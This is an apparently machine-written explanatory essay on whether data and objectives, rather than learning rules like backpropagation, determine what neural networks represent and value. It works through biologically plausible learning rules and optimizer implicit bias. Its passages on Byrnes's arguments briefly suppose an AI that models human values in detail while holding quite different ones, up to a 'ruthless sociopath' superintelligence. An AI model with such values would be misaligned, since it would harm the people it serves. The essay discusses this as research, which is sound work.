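# Whether data and objectives rather than learning rules determine what neural networks represent and value

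## The claim and the parts of training it compares

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, feed the network examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the weights until the outputs improve. In nearly all networks in use today, including the large language models behind chatbots, this procedure relies on backpropagation, which passes the network's error backward, layer by layer, to compute how much a small change in each weight would change the error.

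Many researchers hold that this procedure matters little compared with the examples a network learns from (its data) and the quantity that training drives up or down (its objective). In their view, data and objective largely determine what the network becomes, and any learning procedure that works well would produce much the same network. The claim matters to engineers, but it also affects how much we can learn about AI from humans. Most people come out of childhood caring about at least some other people, and it would be useful to know whether an AI could come to care in a similar way. Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation, however, so lessons from human development may not carry over to AI if the way a system learns shapes what it comes to value. This difference is a much smaller obstacle if data and objective determine nearly all of a system's values.

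Quintin Pope's argument about AI alignment shows why this claim matters. Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, which studies alignment through the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. In an interview with AXRP (2023), he argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process that forms human values. He compared this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The photograph matches the pixels better, but the hand copy may also preserve features nobody thought to ask for, such as the texture or smell of the paint. He described the main process in human learning as "basically loss minimization/reward signals", and in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he wrote that human value formation does not rest on principles very different from those of deep learning. If the brain does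 not use backpropagation, Pope's argument requires reading "the same process" loosely enough to exclude the exact rule for changing weights. The claim about data and objectives would justify that reading.

The premise about brains is unsettled. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, traces the objections to Crick and adds practical ones, such as that the backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass has finished, and that the network must store all its activity in the meantime. But Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, still call it "a major outstanding question" whether the neocortex uses backpropagation. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, modelled a cortical circuit that would implement it, which shows how a brain might use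 backpropagation, but not that any brain does. In mice, according to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, neurons that drove a brain-computer interface in opposite directions received opposite error signals, and the mice failed to learn when the researchers suppressed those signals. So the cortex seems to send individual neurons their own error signals, as backpropagation does, though other learning rules do this too. If brains turn out to approximate backpropagation, there is less reason to worry about carrying lessons over between brains and networks.

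### One training step

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. One training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. With *w* = 1, the network outputs 2. The loss measures how far the output is from the desired one, here as the squared error, (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Training subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from *w*, and this fraction is called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles near 3.

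A large language model does this with billions of weights, and its gradient has one entry for each weight. The input is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The credit assignment problem is working out each weight's share of the error. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes the same problem in animals, where nobody knows how a brain uses the outcome of its behaviour to adjust the right parameters in the right neurons.

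In symbols, a training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + U(θₜ; f, L, Dₜ), starting from θ₀,

where θ stands for all the weights, *f* for the architecture, *L* for the objective, *D*ₜ for the data used at step *t*, and *U* for the learning rule. That gives five ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the one-weight example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data (*D*) | the pair 2 and 6 | a very large body of text |
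| Objective (*L*) | squared error | next-token loss, and later often a reward |
| Architecture (*f*) | output = *w* × input | a transformer of a given size |
| Initial weights (θ₀) | *w* = 1 | random numbers |
| Learning rule (*U*) | subtract 0.05 × gradient | backpropagation plus an optimizer |

The learning rule has two parts. Credit assignment determines how much each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer, such as Adam or Muon, uses that information to update the weights. Finding little difference between several optimizers is not evidence about credit assignment, because backpropagation supplied the gradient every time. The question about brains mostly concerns credit assignment. A biologically plausible rule uses only signals that a real synapse could have available, so it has to replace or approximate backpropagation.

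The line between data and objective is harder to draw. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis*, a short forum post that names the pro-data view, defines data as any information external to the model, including the reward a system receives from its environment. Under that definition, much of the objective counts as data, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative.

In a forum debate, *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, the original post imagined raising an AI much as people raise a child. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, replied that an environment is not training data until somebody specifies how to turn situations into losses or rewards. In his examples, if the chess program AlphaZero were placed in a loving home, with a wrapper that made it wander about until it found a chessboard, it would learn chess. A model trained to predict video of the household would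 produce "I'm hungry" where other people would say it, whatever its own state. The post's author answered that the programmer's shaping could be quite light because the field had already settled most of the details, namely gradient descent and next-token prediction. That may be so, but the author still concedes that an objective has to come from somewhere.

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), Zack M Davis, a programmer who writes on epistemology, makes the converse point that nothing follows from a loss function until one says which data it applies to. "Mean squared error of what?" he asks. It therefore makes sense to test the claim with data and objective as a pair, and to count rewards as part of the objective.

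### How strong a claim?

In its strong form, the claim is that data and objective fix the outcome. *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (James Betker, 2023) goes further and leaves out the objective. Betker, who had been at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained a great many generative models, reported that models trained on the same dataset for long enough, with enough weights, converge to the same point. Large image generators, for example, produce the same images despite quite different architectures and methods of generation. He concluded that architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and optimizer do not determine a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." The post is a practitioner's impression and contains no measurements. The systems he compares also share the goal of reproducing the distribution of the training data, so it is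 not very surprising that those which succeed resemble each other. The harder cases for the claim are those in which the data do not specify what the model should do.

A moderate form of the claim is that data and objective explain most of the differences among networks trained by the learning rules now in use. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis* comes close to this view. It calls data "by far the most important determinant of model performance" and argues that the other inputs follow from the dataset, whose format suggests the architecture and whose size suggests the number of parameters. It acknowledges that the hypothesis assumes an algorithm that can learn from the data effectively, and that for some problems there may be none.

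The moderate form is the most plausible of the three as a description of current practice, but also the easiest to misread. How much of the variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies among the systems compared. In a survey of cars that all burn petrol, fuel type would explain none of the differences in speed. Nearly all large networks use backpropagation, so credit assignment will explain almost nothing about how they differ, even if it matters a great deal. Brains may well fall outside the range of systems compared, so the moderate form, even if true, does not by itself justify an inference from brains to AI.

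The weak form says only that, in practice, someone who wants a different model will get more from changing the data than from changing the learning rule. Beren Millidge defends something between the moderate and weak forms in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares two language models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, which he says have almost the same architecture and training setup but differ vastly in performance. He attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training data, which were larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers suggests that language models may work because of the scale of human data and not just computation.

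In *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, Mihai reports an anecdote that Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, told in a lecture. Google researchers had used a neural network and more data to beat Efros's method for guessing where a photograph was taken. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to try a simple method on the same amount of data. Nearest neighbour, which looks up the most similar stored photographs, did about as well. It has no weights to train, so the learning rule contributed almost nothing to the score in this one task. Efros added that neural networks can do many other things.

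### Representations, values and performance

The claim is about a network's representations and values, whereas almost all of the case for data so far concerns performance or how the outputs look. A network's representations are the patterns of internal activity that encode its inputs. Its values are the stable priorities that show in what it endorses and chooses. Evidence about one does not necessarily settle the other, and a benchmark score settles neither, since two systems can reach the same score through different internal processes.

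*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the gap between representing values and having them. Someone who watches Ahmed queue for an ice cream learns what he wants, what he believes and how queues work, but none of this makes them want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Hunters and soldiers also model the minds of those they are about to kill. A system could therefore represent human values in detail and have quite different ones. Pope's account of values allows for the same gap. He divides values into a tendency for certain plans to come to mind and preferences for ranking the plans that do. Knowing how other people rank plans is neither of these.

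The main opposition to the claim comes from Byrnes, who argues from the objective and the kind of learning and does not really defend the learning rule. During pretraining (the first, long phase of learning to predict text), an observation turns directly into a behaviour: where the text has an "a" next, the model learns to output "a". Byrnes argues that people learn differently. Someone who sees an admired friend skateboarding may take it up, while someone who sees an enemy do it may be put off, and both motives ultimately come from reward signals, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that "because humans would output this" is 99% of the explanation for a current language model's competent output, but would be 0% for a brain-like AI driven by reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he adds that evolution gave humans social instincts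 that keep them from being ruthless, and that a programmer would have to work out how to supply such instincts to an AI.

Adam Marblestone takes up Byrnes's picture in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. He names architectures, learning rules and training signals as the key ingredients of modern AI and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". In the brain, on this account, a learning subsystem that includes the neocortex learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem directs what it learns. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although their learning subsystems have largely the same structure. If this account is right, it supports the claim about learning rules but counts heavily against Betker's version, in which only the dataset matters.

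So Byrnes could accept that backpropagation and a synaptic rule are interchangeable and still deny that human-like data would give a reward-driven AI human-like values. He cites Millidge's essay to support his view that language models get their abilities from imitation. He and the optimists disagree about whether the imitation lasts. One commenter on his 2026 essay suggested that reward training which starts from a model of human text might produce goal-directed systems with human-like goals. Byrnes answered that if such a system kept learning on its own for long enough, the influence of pretraining would fade. In terms of the five ingredients, pretraining supplies the initial weights for later training, and the dispute is over how long the benefit of those weights lasts under a different objective.

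A separate objection concerns how networks learn. Data specify what a network should do on the training examples, but many different solutions may fit those examples equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, agrees that data shape a model's structure but warns that learning can favor a simpler, less accurate solution over an accurate, complex one, which could be dangerous for human values. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, likewise attribute the performance of deep networks to an interplay of architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data. If the learning rule helps determine which solution a network reaches, the strong form of the claim is false, though the moderate form might still be true.

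### What a clean test needs

The obvious experiment is to change one ingredient and hold the other four fixed. Millidge proposed a version of this in which an old recipe and a new one are each trained on old data and on new data, with equal compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a similar experiment that crossed public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

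This supports the weak form, at least at small scale (the write-up says that data quality may matter less for larger models). It falls short as a test of learning rules because each recipe bundles architecture, initial weights and optimizer together, and none replaces backpropagation. But it did retune the learning rate for the different recipes, which any comparison of learning rules also needs to do. A setting that suits one rule can make another perform badly, and the comparison then measures bad tuning.

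The networks being compared must also perform equally well. According to *Local processors* (2026), a review of dendrites and AI, alternatives to backpropagation such as feedback alignment and target propagation have yet to equal it on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, or on large-scale language modelling. If a network trained by one of these rules has unusual representations, the reason may be that it has learned less. An experimenter can address this by choosing a task that both rules master, or by stopping the better learner early. But an easy task may leave no room for the rules to produce different representations, and a network stopped early is not the one its rule would have produced with full training.

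Two networks trained with the same learning rule from different random weights will not come out identical, so a change of rule matters only if it changes the result more than a change of random seed does. The experimenter also has to measure what the networks represent or value, using inputs for which the training data did not determine the response.

For values, the effects of data and learning rules are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its own actions earn, so it generates its own training examples, called on-policy data. Changing the learning rule soon changes how the model acts, which changes the examples it sees next. Even if an experimenter keeps the environment and the reward function the same, the data will differ from the first few updates.

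## Learning rules step by step, and how closely each follows the gradient

Replacing backpropagation with another learning rule tests the claim only if the new rule updates the weights differently. Researchers designed many biologically plausible rules to update them in much the same way, so it helps to understand what each rule computes before looking at the networks it produces.

### One hidden weight under five rules

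Credit assignment becomes a problem once a network has two layers of weights. Suppose one input, *x*, feeds two hidden neurons through the weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, giving them activities *h*₁ = *a*₁*x* and *h*₂ = *a*₂*x*. The hidden neurons feed one output, *y* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂, through the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The error *e* is the desired output minus *y*, and the loss is ½*e*². Let *x* be 1, both hidden weights 1, and the output weights 2 and −1. Both hidden activities are then 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If the desired output is 3, the error is 2.

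The output weights are easy to update because backpropagation changes *wⱼ* in proportion to *e* × *hⱼ*, and both quantities are present at the output neuron. A hidden weight is harder to update because its effect on the output depends on a second weight further along. The table gives the change to *a*₁ and *a*₂ under each rule, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Rule | Change to hidden weight *aⱼ* | Desired output 3 | Desired output −1 |
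|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | *wⱼ e x* | +4, −2 | −4, +2 |
| Feedback alignment, with *b* = (1, 1) | *bⱼ e x* | +2, +2 | −2, −2 |
| Predictive coding | *εⱼ x* | +0.67, −0.33 | −0.67, +0.33 |
| Hebbian | *hⱼ x* | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Error-weighted Hebbian | *e² hⱼ x* | +4, +4 | +4, +4 |

Backpropagation multiplies the error by *wⱼ*. With many outputs, it multiplies a vector of errors by *W*ᵀ, the output weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In a brain, each hidden neuron would need access to the strengths of synapses on other cells. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) credits Grossberg with naming this the weight transport problem.

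Their own rule, feedback alignment, removes the problem by sending the errors back through a matrix *B* of fixed random weights. In the example, this raises both hidden weights, although raising the second makes the output worse. The output still improves overall. With a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the hidden weights takes it from 1 to 1.2, while backpropagation would take it to 2.0. The general condition is that **e**ᵀ*WB***e** must be positive on average, meaning the signal sent back through *B* lies within 90° of the one backpropagation would send (about 72° in this example).

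The angle shrinks during training. The hidden weights accumulate changes that contain *B*, so the hidden activities come to depend on *B*. The output weights then change in proportion to those activities, which pulls *W* towards *B*ᵀ and makes the random feedback useful. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained a linear network this way, the angle started near 90° and soon fell, but never reached zero. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

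An angle of 90° is the right baseline because any two independent vectors in a very high-dimensional space are roughly at right angles, as *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains. An angle consistently below 90° therefore shows real agreement, but possibly not much. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) counts a two-layer network as aligned if the cosine of the angle eventually stays above some positive constant, however small. In *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, Chu and Bacho (2023) found that even high alignment can go with poor performance, and that alignment does not always drive the descent. Feedback alignment may not be best understood as a rough copy of backpropagation. In their earlier preprint, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden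 and colleagues (2014) found that its updates in a linear network were closer to those of a different method, related to Gauss-Newton optimization, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex, in which neurons try to predict one another's activity. During training, the network holds the input and output at their given values and lets the hidden activities, now written *z*ⱼ, settle wherever they minimise the total squared prediction error:

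½(*z*₁ − *a*₁*x*)² + ½(*z*₂ − *a*₂*x*)² + ½(desired output − *w*₁*z*₁ − *w*₂*z*₂)².

The weights change only after settling, each in proportion to the error at its own layer times the incoming activity. In the example, settling shrinks the output error from 2 to ⅓ and leaves errors *εⱼ* of ⅔ and −⅓ at the hidden neurons. Each update uses only quantities from adjacent layers, so the method needs no separate backward pass. At least in this basic form, it still requires weight transport, because settling multiplies the output error by *wⱼ*.

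The resulting hidden update points in exactly the same direction as backpropagation's but is one sixth the size. The factor of six is one plus the squared norm of the output weights, 1 + 2² + (−1)². *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows more generally that, in a linear network with one hidden layer, predictive coding descends a slightly different objective from backpropagation, the loss divided by this quantity. For the output weights, the division also changes the direction of the update. Backpropagation would raise both weights by 2, whereas predictive coding raises them by 0.56 and 0.22, because increasing the norm of the weights also lowers the ratio.

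Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, need no error signal. They strengthen a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a version for neurons that communicate in brief pulses. In its simplest form, if the sending neuron fires a time *s* before the receiving one, the weight rises by *A*₊exp(−*s*/τ), and if it fires *s* after, the weight falls by *A*₋exp(−*s*/τ), where τ sets how quickly the effect fades. As the table's last column shows, asking for the opposite correction reverses the updates of the first three rules but leaves the Hebbian update unchanged. Weighting the update by the squared error does not fix this, because the square gives the size of the error but not its sign.

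### Rules for networks whose activity unfolds over time

The brain's neurons are connected in loops, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. The standard way to train an artificial network with loops, called a recurrent network, is backpropagation through time. This method treats each time step as another layer, stores all the activity, and passes the errors back from the last step to the first. *A Taxonomy of Recurrent Learning Rules* (Martín-Sánchez, Bohté and Otte, 2022) describes two biological objections to it. The method is non-local, because the change at one synapse depends on neurons throughout the network, and non-causal, because that change also depends on activity that has not happened yet.

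Equilibrium propagation applies to recurrent networks that receive an unchanging input and settle into a steady state. The network settles once on its own. Then a weak force, of strength β, nudges the output towards the desired value, and the network settles again. For a hidden weight in a two-layer network, the update is

*x* × (*hⱼ* after the nudge − *hⱼ* before it) / β.

The nudge reaches the hidden neuron through its connection with the output, so the shift in *hⱼ* carries information about *wⱼ* without a separate circuit for errors. The second settling runs forward in time like the first, so errors no longer have to travel backward in time. However, the usual version needs connections of equal strength in both directions, and a synapse has to compare its activity across two phases.

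E-prop deals with time differently. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time*, showed that the exact gradient for the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* can take the form

Σₜ *Lⱼᵗ eⱼᵢᵗ*.

Here *eⱼᵢᵗ* is an eligibility trace, a running record at the synapse of how its recent activity has affected the receiving neuron. *Lⱼᵗ* is a learning signal that reaches that neuron at time *t*. The synapse can update the trace forward in time without any information about the task. In the two-layer example, which has only one time step, the trace is *x* and the learning signal is the error times either *wⱼ* or a random number, so e-prop reduces to backpropagation or feedback alignment, respectively.

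With more time steps, e-prop becomes an approximation. According to Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, it omits the part of the exact learning signal that reflects how a neuron's output influences later activity through the network's connections, including any connection back to itself. It keeps the neuron's direct effect on the loss and the memory inside the cell. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) report in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* that e-prop still approaches the performance of backpropagation through time. The 2019 paper also connects e-prop to spike-timing rules, with the learning signal supplying the task information that those rules lack.

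### Where the match with backpropagation is exact

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) proved that the settled errors in predictive coding equal the gradients of backpropagation for essentially any differentiable program. It also tested this numerically on a function built from a tangent, a square root and a sine, and the errors quickly converged to the exact gradient. This result differs from the factor of six above because it assumes that each neuron's prediction stays fixed while the activities settle, an assumption made explicit in the review *Predictive Coding* (2021). Under this assumption, the output error in the example remains 2 and the hidden errors settle at 4 and −2, as in backpropagation. According to the review, the first update step can match backpropagation even without the assumption.

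Innocenti and colleagues reach a similar result by making the network wide instead. If the weights and learning rates scale with width so that training stays stable and the features still change, the extra term in predictive coding's objective fades as width grows. In linear networks of fixed depth, the relative difference between predictive coding's gradient and backpropagation's shrinks in proportion to 1/width. In deep networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, the difference depends on the ratio of depth to width. The proofs are for linear networks, but in experiments the gradients also agreed closely in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers. They suggest that the brain could implement backpropagation this way, because it is much wider than it is deep.

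Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019), in *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time*, proved that equilibrium propagation matches backpropagation through time step by step under four conditions:

- the input does not change;
- the dynamics derive from a single scalar function, much as a force derives from an energy;
- the network has stayed at its steady state for long enough before the nudge;
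- the nudge is vanishingly small.

The mismatch in their energy-based networks, measured as a relative mean squared error, was around 0.01 with one hidden layer and around 0.1 with more, and it was larger in layers farther from the output. Networks trained by the two methods still performed about equally well, and a convolutional network trained with equilibrium propagation reached about 1% error on MNIST.

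Sequences are harder. In temporal predictive coding, each state is used to predict the next. Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, point out that the basic version treats the previous state as given, so it ignores how the recurrent weights shaped that state. They added this missing influence with real-time recurrent learning, an older method that carries forward a matrix recording how past uses of each weight have affected the current state. The combination provably equals backpropagation through time if the activities fully settle, the predictions in the output pathway stay fixed, and the network passes its original prediction, not the corrected state, to the next step.

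The study compared four methods with the same architecture and, within each run, the same starting weights. "One-step" backpropagation cuts off the error signal after a single time step.

| Method | Copying digits after a delay (accuracy) | Predicting text (bits per byte, lower is better) | English–French translation (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 99.99% | 1.864 | 20.29 |
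| Temporal predictive coding with the added matrix | 99.99% | 1.865 | 20.23 |
| Temporal predictive coding alone | 39.8% | 2.020 | 4.75 |
| One-step backpropagation | 39.8% | 2.018 | 4.58 |

The results fall into two pairs, according to how much of the gradient each method captures. Results within a pair are almost the same whether the gradient comes from backpropagation or predictive coding. The learning rule makes a large difference between the pairs, even with the same data and objective, but mostly because the weaker methods fail to learn the task.

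The experimental setup makes the close agreement within the top pair less surprising. The experiments did not enforce the conditions of the proof, partly because fixing the predictions would mean that settling no longer minimised the prediction error. Instead, Potter and Rhodes tuned the settling process by hand so that its gradient pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction as that of backpropagation on a sample batch. The cosine between the two gradients then stayed relatively close to 1 during training, and the Adam optimizer compensated for most of the differences in size. For both language tasks, all four methods also used the same frozen word or byte embeddings (the network's first encoding of its input), taken from a run with backpropagation.

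### How different rules can learn different features

Feedback alignment and Hebbian rules have no such guarantee, so something else has to predict where they lead. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, developed a theory for this in the limit of infinitely wide networks. It rests on the fact that learning from one example also changes a network's output on others. For each pair of examples μ and ν, a number *K*μν gives the strength of this effect, and the output on μ changes at the rate

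d*f*μ/d*t* = Σν *K*μν Δν,

where Δν is the error signal on example ν. The table of all these numbers is the effective kernel. It tells one how the network generalises while it learns: if *K* is large for two photographs of dogs, correcting the answer on one will also shift the answer on the other.

The kernel is a sum over layers, and each layer contributes a product of two terms:

*K*μν = Σℓ *G̃*μνℓ⁺¹ Φμνℓ.

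Φ measures how similarly layer ℓ represents the two examples. *G̃* measures how well the learning rule's backward signal agrees with the true gradient signal. Every rule therefore has its own kernel, even with identical data, objective, architecture and starting weights. In the theory, every rule trains the last layer with the true gradient, so the rules differ only in how they change the hidden layers.

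How much the rules differ depends on a setting that controls how far features move during training. At one extreme, called the lazy regime, a very wide network can fit the data with such tiny changes to each weight that its hidden features stay as they were at the start. All the rules therefore leave the network with the same representations, but their kernels can still differ. Backpropagation's kernel draws on every layer. Feedback alignment multiplies each layer's contribution by ρ raised to the number of layers above it, where ρ is the correlation between the feedback weights and the initial forward weights. With ρ = 1, feedback alignment has the same kernel as backpropagation. With ρ = 0, it is equivalent to training only the last layer on random features. The error-weighted Hebbian rule is also equivalent to training only the last layer.

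In the rich regime, where features change during training, different learning rules produce different features. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs exactly. When feature learning is weak, the features' alignment with the task grows as the square of the richness setting under both backpropagation and feedback alignment. When it is strong, alignment grows in direct proportion to the setting under backpropagation, but only as its two-thirds power under feedback alignment. Starting with better feedback weights also makes the features move *less* towards the task, which would be surprising if feedback alignment were just backpropagation with added noise. Under the error-weighted Hebbian rule, the features follow the statistics of the inputs and hardly align with the task, so most of the task must be learned in the last layer. Simulations of small, wide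 networks matched these predictions and showed substantial differences in the learned representations.

This is a direct theoretical counterexample to the strong form of the claim, at least for representations. Its practical importance is less clear. The theory covers training on small datasets, and Bordelon and Pehlevan leave open how well the different rules generalise across the range from lazy to rich learning. Differences between kernels may also be small compared with the other differences between real networks, which experiments could test by measuring the representations directly.

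### Which comparisons test the claim

Two rules that compute the same gradient train the same network if the optimizer, data and starting weights are also the same. Finding similar representations afterwards mainly confirms that the mathematics and code are correct. Most comparisons of backpropagation with predictive coding in wide networks, or with equilibrium propagation near its ideal conditions, are weak tests of whether learning rules matter, because the rules are already expected to agree under those conditions. If the brain uses one of these rules, lessons from the brain would carry over to AI because both follow the gradient of a loss, not because data and objective determine the outcome under any rule that works.

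Comparisons with Hebbian rules have the reverse problem. For a single linear neuron with response *h*, the basic Hebbian update is the gradient of ½*h*², so it drives the neuron towards larger responses whatever the task. Replacing backpropagation with this rule therefore changes both the learning rule and the objective in the hidden layers. A spike-timing rule need not follow the gradient of any simple objective. If the representations then differ, someone who thinks that the objective matters and the learning rule does not could reasonably say they expected this.

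Feedback alignment offers a better test, since it lowers the same loss by a noticeably different route. Two routes that both reach low loss may still end at different solutions, depending on the implicit bias of each rule. Feedback alignment has also yet to equal backpropagation on ImageNet, so the fairest comparisons are mostly on small tasks.

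## When data and objective leave the solution open

A problem is underdetermined when several solutions fit the data equally well. The learning rule, the initial weights and the architecture then determine which solution a network reaches.

### One training case and three answers

A linear model with two weights has the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its only training case has the input (1, 2) and the target 5. Any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fit this case perfectly, so the solutions form a line.

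Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input, so *w*₂ moves twice as fast as *w*₁. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2). Sign descent, a simplified version of the Adam optimizer, uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. From the same start, it raises both weights by the same amount and ends at (5/3, 5/3). Gradient descent from a different start, (2, −1), ends at (3, 1). All three solutions have zero loss, but they give different outputs for the new input (2, −1).

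| Rule and starting weights | Final weights | Output for (2, −1) before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 5/3 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 5 |

Gradient descent doesn't change the output for (2, −1), because this input is at right angles to the training input and the weights never move in its direction. Sign descent changes the output, even though the training case contains no information about it.

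Adding a second training case, with input (2, −1) and target 0, leaves (1, 2) as the only weights that fit both cases. Any rule that brings the loss to zero must then end there, whatever the starting weights. If the second target were 5, the only solution would be (3, 1), so the solution that gradient descent from zero reaches on the first case alone is not inherently the right one. The learning rule and initial weights lose their influence when the data become more varied. More data alone is not enough, since a thousand cases with inputs like (2, 4) and (3, 6) would leave the whole line of solutions open.

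How much of this is due to the learning rule depends partly on whether the initial weights count as part of the rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count them in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which would make the rule responsible for every difference in the table. For comparisons with brains, it seems better to treat the two separately, because a brain's starting point comes from genes and early development and could matter even if its learning rule did not.

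### What the optimizer contributes

Gradient descent behaves as it does in this example whenever a linear model is trained with a squared loss. It converges to the solution closest to its starting weights, according to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that the inputs span. Step size and batch size don't change the endpoint, and neither do the usual forms of momentum if training starts from zero.

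This bears on the dispute over whether pretraining has a lasting influence. In a linear model, gradient descent from pretrained weights would preserve the weights along any direction the new data don't constrain, however long training continued. But pretraining's influence could still fade, as Byrnes worries, because a system that learns from rewards keeps encountering new situations, and each may constrain a direction that earlier data didn't. The linear result also isn't guaranteed to hold for deep networks.

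Other optimizers have different biases. Mirror descent, a family of methods that generalises gradient descent, also ends at the solution closest to its start, but under a different measure of distance. For some methods, the endpoint has no simple description. When Gunasekar and colleagues trained a model on the same input as above, (1, 2), with a target of 1, natural gradient descent reached different solutions depending on its step size.

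In classification, if a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate them always reduces it a little more. The weights therefore keep growing during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This convergence is very slow, which may help explain why it is worth training a classifier long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data.

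Gunasekar and colleagues extended this to steepest descent under any norm, meaning any way of measuring the size of a step. Each method approaches the maximum-margin solution for its own norm from any starting weights, as long as the steps are small enough. The choice of optimizer therefore still affects the solution. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), labelled positive. The weights end up pointing along (1, 2) under gradient descent and along (1, 1) under sign descent. For the input (3, −2), the first direction gives 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the two models put it in opposite classes. With AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, the final direction can also depend on the starting weights and the step size.

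These results extend to deep networks to some degree. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine learning research, Lyu and Li proved a similar maximum-margin result for a class of deep networks and observed margins growing during training on MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs.

Architecture also matters. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a model whose weights form a matrix *W*. One can train *W* directly, or write it as a product of two matrices, *UV*ᵀ, and train *U* and *V* instead. Both versions can express the same solutions and have the same minima, but gradient descent on *U* and *V* tends towards simpler matrices, with low nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), whereas gradient descent on *W* does not.

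All of these theorems compare optimizers that receive the true gradient. They refute the strong form of the claim for simple models, but Bordelon and Pehlevan's work is still the more direct theoretical evidence on credit assignment.

### Finding solutions by guessing

A model with two weights may exaggerate the problem. Perhaps nearly all of a large network's solutions behave alike, in which case it would hardly matter how training found one. According to this idea, known as the volume hypothesis, the weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more volume than those that fit the data but generalise poorly.

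In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. They ran the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

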